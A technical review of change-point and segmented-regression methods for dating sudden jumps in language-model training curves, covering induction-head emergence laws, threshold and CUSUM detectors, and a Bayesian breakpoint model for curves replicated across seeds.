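Gentle bends have much wider intervals. Fang and Siegmund simulated 100 observations with a noise standard deviation of 1 and a slope that changed from 0 to 0.05 per observation halfway through. The 95% interval covered 30 observations on average. In annual temperatures for central England since 1659, they found the best single change of slope in 1969, with a corrected p-value of about 0.00006, but the 95% interval runs from 1895 to 1990. Evidence for a change of slope builds up over a long stretch of the curve, so there can be strong evidence that a bend exists even when its location is uncertain. The breakpoint of a gentle bend in a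 training curve should therefore be reported as a range.

### Predicting when induction heads form

The main application of such fits to language-model training is the induction-head study by Aoyama and colleagues. Their main score measures how much a head attends to the token it should copy when a random sequence appears twice. They took the highest-scoring head at each checkpoint, fitted three segments to the curve of these scores, and used the first breakpoint, or knot, as the emergence time.

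Aoyama and colleagues fixed the number of segments at three beforehand because the curves appeared to have a flat start, an abrupt rise and a plateau. This makes the emergence times comparable between models, but the fits are not evidence for two breakpoints, because a three-segment fit returns a first breakpoint for any curve, even one that rises gradually or never rises. Three of their models, with context sizes (the number of tokens a model sees at once) of 4, 8 and 16, had nearly flat curves. They excluded these models using a separate test, in which they simulated random attention and found that the models' scores were no better than chance.

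That left 35 models: 29 of their own, with 50 to 350 million parameters, and six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. A regression on the logarithms gave

U = e^13.26 · B^(−0.369) · C^(−0.616),

where U is the number of updates (training steps) before the first knot, B the batch size and C the context size. Doubling the context size divides the number of updates by about 1.5. Model size made no detectable difference (p = 0.97).

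When Aoyama and colleagues converted updates to tokens, predicted and observed emergence times had a correlation of r = .986. This slightly overstates how well the law predicts, because the number of tokens is U·B·C and the experimenter sets B and C, so part of the agreement is automatic. A harder test is to fit the law to 28 models and predict U for the other seven. Over five such splits, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variance. That is still good for a formula with three constants, and before training starts a developer can use it to estimate roughly where to place dense checkpoints.

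Aoyama and colleagues ran six configurations on three seeds each. They list the emergence times without a unit, but the numbers fit the law only if they are base-10 logarithms of the number of updates. The table shows them as update counts, along with the gap between saved checkpoints at that point in training.

| Batch size, context size | Mean (log₁₀) | SD (log₁₀) | Mean in updates | SD in updates | Checkpoint gap in updates |
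|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 64 | 4.308 | 0.060 | 20,300 | 2,800 | 9,800 |
| 16, 256 | 3.828 | 0.064 | 6,700 | 990 | 2,400 |
| 16, 1,024 | 3.507 | 0.029 | 3,200 | 210 | 610 |
| 16, 2,048 | 3.458 | 0.008 | 2,900 | 50 | 310 |
| 128, 1,024 | 2.987 | 0.023 | 970 | 50 | 760 |
| 512, 1,024 | 2.910 | 0.034 | 810 | 60 | 190 |

The standard deviations between seeds range from about 2% to 15% of the mean, and in every row they are less than half the gap between checkpoints. A fitted knot can fall between checkpoints, but its position then depends on one or two scores on the climb and on the assumption that the climb is straight. Some of the agreement between seeds may therefore come from their shared checkpoint schedule. The results still rule out large differences between these seeds.

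The law's errors are larger than the differences between seeds. For a batch size of 16 and a context size of 2,048, it predicts about 1,900 updates, but the three seeds averaged 2,900. For a batch size of 128 and a context size of 1,024, it predicts about 1,300, but they averaged 970. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the law to these six configurations alone, the exponent for batch size moved from −0.37 to −0.47, with a standard deviation between seeds of only 0.03. The choice of configurations evidently affects the exponent more than the seed does.

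The exponents also depend on the choice of score. Dating emergence by the model's accuracy at completing the repeated sequence changed them to −0.59 for batch size and −0.80 for context size. In a single run, the curves for the different scores all jump at roughly the same time, but their knots shift by different amounts when the training set-up changes, so a law fitted to one score should not be used to predict a knot in another.

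### Other rules for dating a jump

Researchers often locate jumps using rules that don't involve fitting a segmented line. On the worked example curve without noise, the common rules place the same jump at training steps more than 1,000 apart.

| Rule | Date on the worked curve |
|---|---|
| First breakpoint of a three-segment fit | 4,000 |
| Largest change of slope, measured over 1,000 steps | 4,000 |
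| First checkpoint with a score of at least 0.1 | 4,200 |
| First checkpoint with a score of at least 0.5 | 5,200 |
| Single shift in the mean | about 5,000 |

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used the largest change of slope. For a score f and a chosen distance Δ, they define

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps and the second is the gain over the previous Δ, so the rule finds the point of greatest acceleration. Chen and colleagues applied it to three seeds of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. In each run, attention heads that track grammatical relations appeared abruptly, and accuracy on a grammar test broke upwards soon afterwards. The rule suits this purpose because it dates the start of a rise and needs no decision about the number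 of segments. (For a loss, which falls during a jump, the analyst has to reverse the sign first. Otherwise the rule finds the end of the drop.)

Its weakness is that it uses only three scores at a time. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.03, the expression in the formula has a standard deviation of 0.03·√6, or 0.073. When Δ is one checkpoint gap of 200 steps, the true corner contributes only 0.088, and noise will often produce a larger value elsewhere on the curve. When Δ = 1,000, the corner contributes 0.44 and stands out, although noise can still move the date by a checkpoint or so. If Δ is longer than the climb, several dates tie. With Δ = 3,000, every t from 3,000 to 4,000 gives the same value.

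He, Cheng and Zhao (2023), in *Multiple Testing of Local Extrema for Detection of Structural Breaks*, turn the same idea into a statistical test. They smooth the curve, look for peaks in its second derivative, which occur exactly at a change of slope, and compute a p-value for each peak. A step in level instead produces a peak in the first derivative, and a peak and a trough in the second derivative, one on each side of the step. An analyst who looked only for the largest acceleration would therefore date an upward step too early, by about the width of the smoothing window.

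Threshold rules are simpler still. Baherwani and colleagues date a capability to the first step at which the correct next token is the model's top prediction. Some seeds of their smaller models never reached that point, so the rule gives them no date, whereas a three-segment fit would have given one. Thresholds also work well for ordering many skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) applied fixed thresholds to models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and found that skills emerged in much the same order across model families.

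However, the date depends on the threshold. On the worked curve, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 moves the date from 4,200 to 5,800. A low threshold gives a date closer to the start of the rise but is easier to cross by accident. With noise of 0.03, there is a 7% chance that at least one of the 20 checkpoints on the lower plateau exceeds 0.1. Baherwani and colleagues guarded against this by checking that models did not revert to a wrong answer after the first success. Most importantly, a slow, steady improvement also crosses a threshold, so a crossing is not evidence of a jump.

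### Mean-shift detectors on a sloping curve

Many standard change-point programs look for shifts in the mean. They assume that the score is constant, apart from noise, until it steps to a new constant level. The basic tool is the CUSUM statistic (from "cumulative sum"), which compares the averages before and after a possible change at position k in a list of n scores:

C(k) = √(k(n − k)/n) · |average of the first k − average of the rest|.

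Binary segmentation splits the list where C is largest, if that value passes a threshold, then repeats the search within each part. PELT, which Rahbar used on Pythia checkpoints, finds the set of splits that minimises the squared error around the segment averages plus a penalty per split.

These methods give misleading results when the curve has a slope. Suppose a score rises by 0.01 at each of 50 checkpoints. The averages before and after any cut differ by 0.25. The square-root factor is largest in the middle, so C peaks there at 0.88. With noise of 0.03, C²/σ² is about 870, far above the conservative threshold of 2 ln 50 = 7.8 that Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz derive. The detector therefore reports a change in the middle of a straight line. The mean does change along the line, but that isn't evidence of a jump.

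Fryzlewicz (2014), in *Wild Binary Segmentation for Multiple Change-Point Detection*, tested his own mean-shift method on curves with linear trends, simulating each 1,000 times. The method usually detected no changes in very shallow trends, but in steeper ones it detected false changes, typically towards the middle of the sloping stretch and sometimes near its edges. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) compared PELT and wild binary segmentation with a new method on data with a linear trend and no true change, and found both older methods substantially worse at avoiding false detections.

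This is another reason to doubt the change that Rahbar dated to step 256, the tenth of 19 checkpoints. A mean-shift search limited to one change would have split the checkpoints just before or just after the tenth even if the index had risen steadily from one checkpoint to the next. A segmented fit to the same values could test whether the slope changes at all.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) shows how far two detectors can disagree on the same training run. They trained a small language model and tracked how strongly it preferred grammatical to ungrammatical sentences in 67 categories. They dated the change in each category with a CUSUM search and with a search from the ruptures software library that looks for any change in the distribution of scores. In the nine categories where the correct preference appeared late, the average date was step 20,367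 by CUSUM and step 6,994 by ruptures. For one test of causative verbs, the dates were steps 30,000 and 8,200.

Manna and colleagues used a version of CUSUM without the square-root factor, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Without that factor, CUSUM is more likely to pick splits near the ends of the list, because one of the two averages there covers very few checkpoints and is noisier. On a straight trend, the unweighted difference is the same at every split, so noise alone determines the date. Many of their CUSUM dates fall at step 350 or after step 20,000, whereas all the ruptures dates lie between 3,450 and 9,750. They preferred CUSUM because it separated the categories more clearly, but noise and a trend would also produce CUSUM dates scattered towards both ends.

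Fearnhead and Grose show that differencing the scores is a poor way to find changes of slope. Subtracting each score from the next turns a change of slope into a shift in the mean, but it also increases the noise and discards much of the information about where the slope changed, so corners that are easy to see in the raw curve almost vanish. Binary segmentation with hinges in place of steps also fails, because it begins by fitting a single bend to a curve that may have several. On the worked curve, it places that first bend at step 7,600, in the middle of the upper plateau, and never corrects it. Fitting all the hinges together avoids this problem.

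## Bayesian inference for curves replicated across seeds

*Bayesian Detection of Piecewise Linear Trends in Replicated Time-Series* (Papastamoulis, Furukawa and colleagues, 2020) fits one curve to all the replicate growth curves of a fungal strain together and obtains a posterior over the number and positions of the breakpoints. The replicates are repeat cultures of the same strain, and in a training study they would be runs with different seeds. An analyst with ten seeds could instead fit a segmented line to each run and compare the ten sets of breakpoints.

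Replicates also give a better measure of the noise. In a single run, the scatter around the fitted line includes both noise and any mismatch between the line and the true curve. With several seeds, the analyst can measure the noise from the spread of scores at the same checkpoint, without assuming a shape for the curve.

### The model

Let X_tr be the score of seed r at checkpoint t, with T checkpoints and R seeds. The model is

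X_tr ~ N(μ(t), σ_t²),

which means that each score comes from a normal distribution with mean μ(t) and variance σ_t². The mean is the same for every seed. The variance can change from one checkpoint to the next, so the model can allow for scores that are noisier in the middle of a jump, which an ordinary least-squares fit can't do.

The mean curve μ is continuous and piecewise linear. A height θ at each breakpoint, and at the first and last checkpoints, determines it completely. Between two neighbouring breakpoints a and b,

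μ(t) = θ_a + (θ_b − θ_a)·(t − a)/(b − a).

These are the same curves that hinges produce, but described by their heights at the breakpoints instead of their changes of slope. In the earlier worked example, the breakpoints at steps 4,000 and 6,000 are checkpoints 20 and 30. The heights there are θ₂₀ = 0.02 and θ₃₀ = 0.90, so the height midway between them is μ(25) = 0.46.

The model makes the strong assumptions that all seeds share the same breakpoints and that a seed scoring above the mean at one checkpoint is no more likely than other seeds to do so at the next.

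One analysis can cover several series, such as different fungal strains or benchmark tasks. Each series has its own number and positions of breakpoints, which all its replicates share.

### The priors

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to

likelihood × P(heights) × P(positions given their number) × P(number).

The likelihood is the probability of the measured scores for a given curve. The other three factors are priors, which describe what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the scores.

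The prior on the number of breakpoints, ℓ, affects the result most. Papastamoulis and colleagues use a "complexity prior",

P(ℓ) ∝ exp(−α·ℓ·ln(b(T − 2)/ℓ)),

with α = 2 and b = 3.72 by default. T − 2 is the number of checkpoints where a breakpoint can sit, since the first and last are excluded. The formula offsets the rapid growth in the number of ways to place ℓ breakpoints. Without such a penalty, large values of ℓ would have an advantage simply because they offer so many curves to choose from. The odd value of b comes from a theorem by Castillo and van der Vaart on a related problem, in which most of a long list of means are zero. If b exceeds 1 + e, or about 3.718, the prior falls fast enough for the posterior to concentrate on the true sparse pattern as data accumulate.

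The prior on the first breakpoint's position is uniform over all checkpoints that leave room for the other breakpoints. The prior on the second is then uniform over the remaining checkpoints after the first, and so on.

Each height has a normal prior,

θ_t ~ N(μ₀_t, σ_t²/ν₀),

where μ₀_t is the average score at checkpoint t over all series and replicates. The constant ν₀ sets the strength of the prior. At the default of 0.1, the prior carries as much weight as a tenth of one replicate, and its standard deviation is 3.2 times that of the noise.

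### What a breakpoint costs under the defaults

With 100 checkpoints, the prior weight of one breakpoint relative to none is

exp(−2·ln(3.72 × 98)) = 1/364.6² ≈ 7.5 in a million.

On a natural-log scale, this is a penalty of 11.8 nats. The prior on positions then divides that weight among 98 checkpoints, so a breakpoint at one particular checkpoint has a further penalty of ln 98 = 4.6 nats. The table gives the corresponding penalties for more breakpoints. The last column assumes every set of positions is equally likely, which is only roughly true of this prior.

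| Breakpoints | Total cost of the number (nats) | Cost of the last one added (nats) | Possible sets of positions | Cost of naming the set (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 98 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 20.8 | 9.0 | 4,753 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 28.8 | 8.0 | 152,096 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 36.1 | 7.3 | 3,612,280 | 15.1 |

The default prior is far stricter than its rationale requires. Papastamoulis and colleagues base the prior on the idea that the probability of ℓ breakpoints should be inversely proportional to the number of ways to place them. Under that rule, the probability of one breakpoint would be 1 in 98. The default gives 1 in 133,000, and setting α = 1 gives 1 in 365.

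This strictness protects strongly against false breakpoints. When the true curve is straight, the chance that the scores favour one breakpoint over none by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k, averaged over the lines that the prior allows. One breakpoint becomes more probable than none only if the scores favour it by a factor of 133,000, so this should happen less than once in 133,000 analyses of straight curves. With α = 1, the limit is still below 0.3%. Unlike a significance test, this analysis needs no separate correction for the search over positions, because the posterior averages over positions instead of picking the best one. The guarantee depends on the noise model being right.

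The heights add a further penalty because the data have to narrow a vague prior to a precise value. For ten seeds, 100 checkpoints and a breakpoint halfway through the run, the standard deviation of the new height shrinks from 3.2σ to about 0.11σ. The added penalty is the logarithm of the ratio of these two values, about 3.4 nats, which brings the total penalty for a breakpoint at a named checkpoint to 19.7 nats.

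A change of slope that is Z standard errors from zero improves the log-likelihood by Z²/2. To outweigh the penalty for adding a breakpoint, it therefore needs a Z of about 6.3, or somewhat less if several neighbouring positions fit almost equally well, because their probabilities add up. A correct 5% test on a single run needed only 2.60. Z grows with the square root of the number of seeds, so a bend with Z = 2 in each run, too weak to detect in any single run, reaches 2√10 = 6.3 when ten seeds are fitted together.

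The evidence for a clear jump easily outweighs the prior penalty for adding breakpoints. In the worked example, the 50 checkpoints of a single run favour two breakpoints over a straight line by about 740 nats. The penalty from the priors on the number and positions of breakpoints is about 25 nats.

### How the sampler works

This posterior has no convenient formula. Papastamoulis and colleagues note that the heights could be integrated out exactly for any given set of breakpoints, but there are too many sets to do this for all of them. They instead use a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, which moves randomly among the possible curves and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. If 95% of the sampled curves have two breakpoints, the posterior probability of two breakpoints is about 95%.

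At each step the program proposes a change and computes

ratio = (posterior of new curve / posterior of old curve) × (chance of proposing the way back / chance of proposing the way there).

It accepts the change with probability 1 if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise with probability equal to the ratio. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Each iteration runs through four kinds of move:

1. Add or delete a breakpoint. To add one, the program picks a segment at random and then a random checkpoint inside it. To delete one, it picks an existing breakpoint at random.
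2. Shift all the heights by small random amounts. The variance of each shift is 0.05 times that of the noise.
3. Move the breakpoints while keeping their number. Half the time the program shifts every breakpoint by at most one checkpoint, and half the time it shifts a single breakpoint by a longer distance, up to a twentieth of the series. The long shifts help it to leave a position that is only locally the best.
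4. Redraw from the prior the heights of all checkpoints that are not in use as breakpoints or ends.

For example, suppose the current curve is a straight line over 100 checkpoints, and the program proposes a breakpoint that improves the log-likelihood by 10 nats. The likelihood ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the prior on the number of breakpoints multiplies it by 7.5 in a million. The 1-in-98 prior on the position cancels the 1-in-98 chance of proposing that checkpoint. Another factor of one half applies because the program proposes a deletion only half the time when a curve has one breakpoint. The acceptance ratio is 0.08, so the program accepts the breakpoint 8% of the time. It would always accept an improvement of 12.5 nats or more.

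The published formula for the ratio used to add a breakpoint shows the prior on positions but not the prior on the number of breakpoints. The general rule requires both, so anyone who rewrites the sampler should check this step.

### Why every checkpoint has a height

Adding a breakpoint normally adds a parameter, since a curve with one breakpoint has three heights and a curve with two has four. The Metropolis–Hastings rule compares probability densities, but it cannot compare a density over three numbers with a density over four, just as a length cannot be compared with an area. The usual remedy is Green's 1995 reversible-jump method, which draws extra random numbers to make the dimensions match and corrects for the change of variables. Its moves take some care to design.

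Papastamoulis and colleagues avoid the problem by always keeping a height for every checkpoint, including those the curve doesn't use. With 100 checkpoints and breakpoints at checkpoints 20 and 30, the curve uses only θ₁, θ₂₀, θ₃₀ and θ₁₀₀, and the other 96 heights don't affect the fit. To add a breakpoint at checkpoint 60, the program starts using the existing value of θ₆₀. The number of parameters never changes, so the ordinary rule applies.

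The drawback is that an unused height is a random draw from the prior and usually lies far from the data. With ten seeds, θ₆₀ has to fall within roughly a tenth of σ of the right value, but the prior is more than 30 times as wide, and most proposed additions fail for this reason alone. The fourth move redraws the unused heights at every iteration, so the sampler can try a good breakpoint with many different heights. The published analyses ran 70,000 iterations per series and discarded the first 20,000 because they depend on the starting point.

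### Estimating the noise

The sampler also needs the variances σ_t². The simplest approach is to estimate them beforehand from the spread between replicates and treat them as known, with either a separate variance for each series or one shared by all series at a given checkpoint. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the variances as unknown and sample them along with the other parameters.

Sampling all the unknowns together is more principled, but in simulations the sampler got stuck in improbable regions when it started at random, so Papastamoulis and colleagues had to start it from the output of a fixed-variance run. The shared variance estimate did slightly better than separate ones, even though the simulated series had different variances. Three replicates are too few to estimate a variance well at each time point, and pooling over many series more than made up for wrongly assuming equal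 variances. A study with ten seeds and a single task has no other series to pool over.

### Reading the output

The analysis starts with the posterior over the number of breakpoints. If 47,500 of the 50,000 retained iterations for the worked example have two breakpoints and 2,500 have three, the posterior probability of two breakpoints is 0.95.

The analyst next estimates the breakpoints' positions, conditional on their number. Among the 47,500 iterations with two breakpoints, the first might be at checkpoint 19 in 20%, checkpoint 20 in 55% and checkpoint 21 in 25%. The analyst would then report a start at step 4,000, with an interval from 3,800 to 4,200. Because breakpoints can only be placed at checkpoints, the start is uncertain by about half the gap between checkpoints in each direction, even if every iteration places it at checkpoint 20.

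This order matters when the number of breakpoints is uncertain. If two breakpoints have a probability of 0.55 and three have 0.45, the second breakpoint may be the end of the climb in one fit and a corner partway up in the other. Averaging the two positions would then give a position that neither fit supports. It is better to report both fits and note which breakpoints they share. An interval computed only from the fits with two breakpoints also ignores the 45% chance that there are three.

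The interval is for the breakpoint of the shared curve. More seeds make it narrower, so it can't be used to predict when the next seed will jump.

Two chains with different starting points should give similar probabilities. For one comparison of priors, Papastamoulis and colleagues averaged the results of 20 independent chains.

### Tests on simulated curves

Papastamoulis and colleagues simulated 1,000 series, each with 1,000 time points, three replicates and between zero and nine breakpoints. To violate their assumption that replicates change at the same time, they shifted each replicate's breakpoints an average of two time points forwards or backwards. They also let the replicates differ in height at the ends of each segment.

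The estimates centred on the true number of breakpoints, whatever that number was. They improved when the simulated data followed the model exactly. As expected, they were higher with α = 1 than with α = 2. Changing ν₀ made little difference.

These curves were fairly easy to segment. A typical simulated slope was 0.24 per time point, so even with nine breakpoints a typical segment of 100 points rose or fell by 24 units, while the average noise variance never exceeded 10, a standard deviation of about 3. The shifts between replicates were also tiny. Two time points in 1,000 is 0.2% of the series, or a fifth of the interval between checkpoints in a run with 100 checkpoints. In the induction-head experiments of Aoyama and colleagues, emergence times varied between seeds by 2% to 15% of their mean. The simulations show that the method tolerates slight disagreement between replicates, but they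 don't test disagreement that large.

The simulations also included the narrowest-over-threshold method, which looks for the shortest stretches of a series that contain clear evidence of a change. It often found too many breakpoints, but Papastamoulis and colleagues say the comparison was not fair. The method accepts only one series with constant noise, so they had to average the replicates first, and the noise in their data varied over time. The result is a reason not to average seeds and then ignore the changing noise, but it does not show which method is better on data that suit both.

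### Results on fungal growth

The real data came from *Aspergillus fumigatus*, a fungus that infects human lungs. The team's biologists grew 411 mutants, each lacking one gene that regulates other genes, and measured the optical density of the cultures every ten minutes for 48 hours, giving 289 time points. They repeated the experiment three times.

According to the paper, 343 mutants had three growth phases, 35 had two, 12 had one and 21 had four. These figures may be counts of breakpoints instead. In the model, a curve with ℓ breakpoints has ℓ + 1 phases, yet the paper later describes the same 12 slow mutants as having one breakpoint, and therefore two phases. It also shows a curve with four breakpoints, and therefore five phases, but lists no mutant with five. If the figures do count breakpoints, the typical curve had three breakpoints and four phases.

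The mutants with the fewest breakpoints grew most slowly, probably because they had not reached the later phases when the experiment ended. A training run that stopped before a jump would also show fewer breakpoints. Earlier studies had described seven of the 12 slowest mutants, and all seven had defects in their form. This agrees with the classification, but a simple ranking by growth might have picked out the same mutants.

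The choice of prior changed the results a great deal. A common alternative is the Poisson distribution with mean 1, under which one breakpoint is as probable as none and two are half as probable as one. On four example mutants, the two priors gave these numbers:

| Mutant | Complexity prior | Poisson prior |
|---|---|---|
| Plate 5 E1 | 1 | 5 |
| Plate 1 F4 | 2 | 5 |
| Plate 1 A3 | 3 | 6 |
| Plate 2 C4 | 4 | 7 |

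The extra breakpoints marked very small changes of slope. In the simulations, where the true number was known, the Poisson prior also gave too many breakpoints. Real fungal growth curves have no true number to compare with, since they are not made of exact straight lines. With enough data, a fit with a weak prior will keep adding breakpoints where the curves bend slightly. Papastamoulis and colleagues say they wanted minimal models because these are easier to interpret. The number of breakpoints therefore depends partly on how much detail the analyst wants.

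The positions of the breakpoints depended less on the prior than their number did. The fit with the Poisson prior had a breakpoint everywhere the fit with the complexity prior had one. Someone analysing training runs can do the same check by repeating the fit with α = 1 and seeing which breakpoints appear under both settings.

### What to change for training runs

Several features of the model suit fungal cultures but can mislead when the replicates are training runs.

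**Spacing.** The formula for μ(t) uses the checkpoint's number, not its training step, so it assumes evenly spaced checkpoints. Fungal readings taken every ten minutes meet this condition. The full list of Pythia checkpoints does not, and would produce the false corner described earlier. The simplest fix is an evenly spaced subset, such as the 144 checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000 at intervals of 1,000. On a log axis, the 18 checkpoints at or near powers of two from 1 to 128,000 are almost evenly spaced. Another option is to keep every checkpoint and put the actual training steps into the formula for μ(t), which can be done without changing the sampler.

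The prior on positions favours late breakpoints, because each one is drawn uniformly from the positions available after the previous one. With 100 checkpoints and two breakpoints, the pair (98, 99) has a prior probability of 1/97 and the pair (2, 3) has 1/9,409. Papastamoulis and colleagues chose this prior because all their cultures began with a flat stretch and differed more towards the end. In language models, however, induction heads form near the start of training.

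The prior's tilt toward late changes is usually modest. Under the prior, a jump from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 5 is about five times less probable than one from 80 to 82, a difference of 1.6 nats, and with a single breakpoint there is no tilt. An easy test is to rerun the analysis with the checkpoints in reverse order, which leaves the likelihood unchanged but makes the prior favour early changes. If both runs give the same breakpoints, the tilt does not matter.

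The prior on each height is centred on the average over all series. That is reasonable for 411 strains of one fungus, but benchmark tasks can have completely different curves. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 and a task has a breakpoint at a height 0.4 away from the average of all tasks. With ν₀ = 0.1, the prior standard deviation is 0.095, so that height is 4.2 prior standard deviations from the average and the breakpoint incurs an extra penalty of 8.9 nats. With ν₀ = 0.005, the value used in the main simulations, the penalty is below half a nat.

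Fitting each task separately removes the problem, though μ₀_t is then the average of the same scores that the model fits. This uses the data twice, but the prior is so weak that this should have little effect on the heights.

**Units.** The most serious trap is in the variance estimate. Papastamoulis and colleagues give the variance a prior with two constants, α₀ and β₀, both 1 by default. For a single series, their formula then reduces to

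estimated σ_t² = (S + 2)/R,

where S is the sum of squared differences between the seeds' scores and their mean at that checkpoint. With ten seeds, the estimate can never be below 0.2, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.45. If scores are accuracies between 0 and 1 and the true standard deviation is 0.03, the noise estimate is about 15 times too large.

In the ten-seed example, this error reduces the evidence for the jump from about 7,400 nats to 33. The priors on the number, positions and heights together subtract about 31 of those, so the analysis could miss a rise from 2% to 90%. The fungal study avoided this problem because it shared the variance across 411 mutants, which lowered the minimum standard deviation to 0.04.

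Entering the scores as percentages solves the problem, because the added 0.2 is then small compared with a noise variance of 9. Alternatively, the analyst can set β₀ to half the expected noise variance, which makes the estimate correct on average. β₀ should not be zero, because every seed may score exactly 0 on an early plateau, and the estimated variance would then be zero as well.

### Software and published uses

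The model is available as an R package called `beast`. *Bayesian Estimation of Change-Points in the Slope of Multivariate Time-Series* (Papastamoulis, 2026) documents version 1.2, released in February 2026. The package takes the data as a list with one table per seed, and each table has a row for every checkpoint and a column for every task. It has no input for training times, and the `timeScale` setting only changes plot labels.

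The constant α of the complexity prior is confusingly called `gammaParameter`, and the setting `tau` controls the size of the random shifts in the heights and is unrelated to the breakpoints τ. The default `tau` of 0.05 suits a few replicates. With a hundred seeds, the heights are known so precisely that most shifts of that size will be rejected, so a lower value is better if the reported acceptance rates are close to zero. `zeroNormalization` forces every series to start at zero, and the manual advises against using it outside the fungal data. The Poisson prior is available but marked "not suggested".

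The output contains the posterior over the number of breakpoints. For the most probable number only, it also contains the sampled positions, from which an analyst can compute intervals, and the median and variance of each position. If a model with one more breakpoint is nearly as probable, the analyst can see its positions by lowering α slightly until that number becomes the most probable.

`beast` is easily confused with `Rbeast`, an unrelated package whose main function is also called `beast`. Rbeast implements the "Bayesian Estimator of Abrupt change, Seasonal change and Trend", which Kaiguang Zhao published in 2019 for satellite data. In its trend model each segment has its own intercept and slope, so the line can jump at a breakpoint instead of only changing slope. It can also fit seasonal cycles, which training curves don't have. In a typical use, *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm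 Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) turned off the seasonal part and looked for changes in weekly reactions to news posts.

Rbeast has been used in work closer to neural networks than `beast` has. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used Rbeast to find single words at which GPT-3.5's likely final answer changes suddenly. At each token of an answer, they had the model complete the text many times and measured how far the distribution of final answers had moved from where it started. Rbeast then searched that series for sudden changes. Time in this series is the token position in a trained model's answer, not the training step.

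Rbeast rescales each series before fitting, so when a series hardly moved, the program enlarged tiny fluctuations and reported false changes. Bigelow and colleagues adjusted the noise prior by hand and added a little random noise to the data to suppress these false changes. The same problem would affect flat learning curves.

They accepted a change when the posterior probability of at least one change was more than nine times that of none. How strongly the data must favour a change to meet this threshold depends on the prior. Under the default complexity prior with 100 checkpoints, the data must favour a single breakpoint by a factor of 1.2 million for its odds to reach nine to one.

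No published study appears to have applied the Papastamoulis model to neural network training. Rahbar, and separately Manna and colleagues, searched training checkpoints for change points, but they used other algorithms and did not pool replicates. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), cited by Bigelow and colleagues, compares seeds differently. It uses a hidden Markov model, which describes each run as a path through a small number of unobserved states. Runs with different seeds can take different paths, and some pass through "detour states" linked to slower convergence. Unlike a single shared curve, the model allows for these differences between seeds, but it outputs a sequence of states instead of a change in slope at a given step.

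Without a published example to follow, an analyst should first try the model on artificial learning curves. These should have the same number of seeds, the same checkpoints and about the same noise as the real runs, with breakpoints at known positions in some curves and none in others. This test would expose the variance problem immediately, because the program would fit a straight or nearly straight line to curves with an obvious jump.

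## Noise that persists from one checkpoint to the next

Each checkpoint continues from the weights of the one before, so a run that is ahead of the average curve usually stays ahead for a while. This persistence is called autocorrelation. The shared-curve model of Papastamoulis and colleagues assumes that a seed's deviations from the average curve are independent from one checkpoint to the next, so the fit counts one stretch of good luck as many separate pieces of evidence.

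### Evidence from training runs

Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's multiple-choice answers during training with its final answers. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed there until about step 10,000, then rose for the rest of the run. A model that has settled on a wrong answer loses the same point at every later checkpoint. In the two unstable runs, weight statistics diverged from those of the other seeds long before the scores did. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* also found that instability across seeds appears early in training.

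Testing the same weights again separates lasting differences between seeds from evaluation noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) did this for small reinforcement-learning agents. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for agents with a memory (LSTMs) and 37% for agents without one (MLPs). The rest came from lasting differences between seeds. These figures are based on final scores, so they show how much of a difference remains on a second test, but not how long it lasts during training.

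A lasting difference between seeds need not mean that one produced a better model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that image classifiers trained identically except for the seed could differ by more than one percentage point in test accuracy. After long training, the seeds that did well on one part of the test set did hardly better than average on another part. A breakpoint fit is affected in much the same way whether or not the model is better, because every checkpoint is tested on the same questions and a seed that happens to suit them can score higher repeatedly.

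*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) compares the average learning curves of two groups of five agents, all trained with identical settings except for the random seed. A t-test across the whole of training gave p = 0.0016. Persistent noise is a plausible reason for this misleading result, since a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead for much of the curve.

### Offsets, drifts and wandering

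We can write the score of seed r at checkpoint t as

X_tr = μ(t) + u_r + v_r·t + w_tr + e_tr.

Here u_r is a constant offset, v_r·t is a linear drift, w_tr is slow wandering, and e_tr is independent noise from the test. Persistent deviations differ in the damage they do to the breakpoint fit.

Offsets and drifts cannot create a false breakpoint or move a real one. Averaged over the seeds, they add a straight line to μ(t), which changes only the heights and slopes of the segments.

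Seed offsets that persist from one checkpoint to the next can hide a real bend, because the model estimates its noise from the spread between seeds. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 4 points and the independent noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The spread at each checkpoint is then √17, or about 4.1 points, even though the average curve scatters around its segments as if the noise were 1 point. A bend that is really 12 standard errors from zero appears to be only 2.9, well below the roughly 6.3 that the default priors require.

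The analyst can remove this problem before fitting breakpoints. For each seed, the analyst calculates the deviation from the average over seeds at each checkpoint, fits a straight line to these deviations, and subtracts that line from the seed's scores. The deviations sum to zero across seeds at every checkpoint, and so do the fitted lines, so subtracting them lowers the variance estimate without changing the average curve. Papastamoulis and colleagues mention a separate mean for each replicate as a possible extension of their model.

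Wandering noise is worse because it can bend the average curve. If a few seeds drift upwards together for 40 checkpoints and then fall back, the curve gets a corner that no other set of seeds would reproduce. The published simulations did not test for this, because each replicate followed straight lines between breakpoints, so its persistent deviations could bend only at or very near a true breakpoint.

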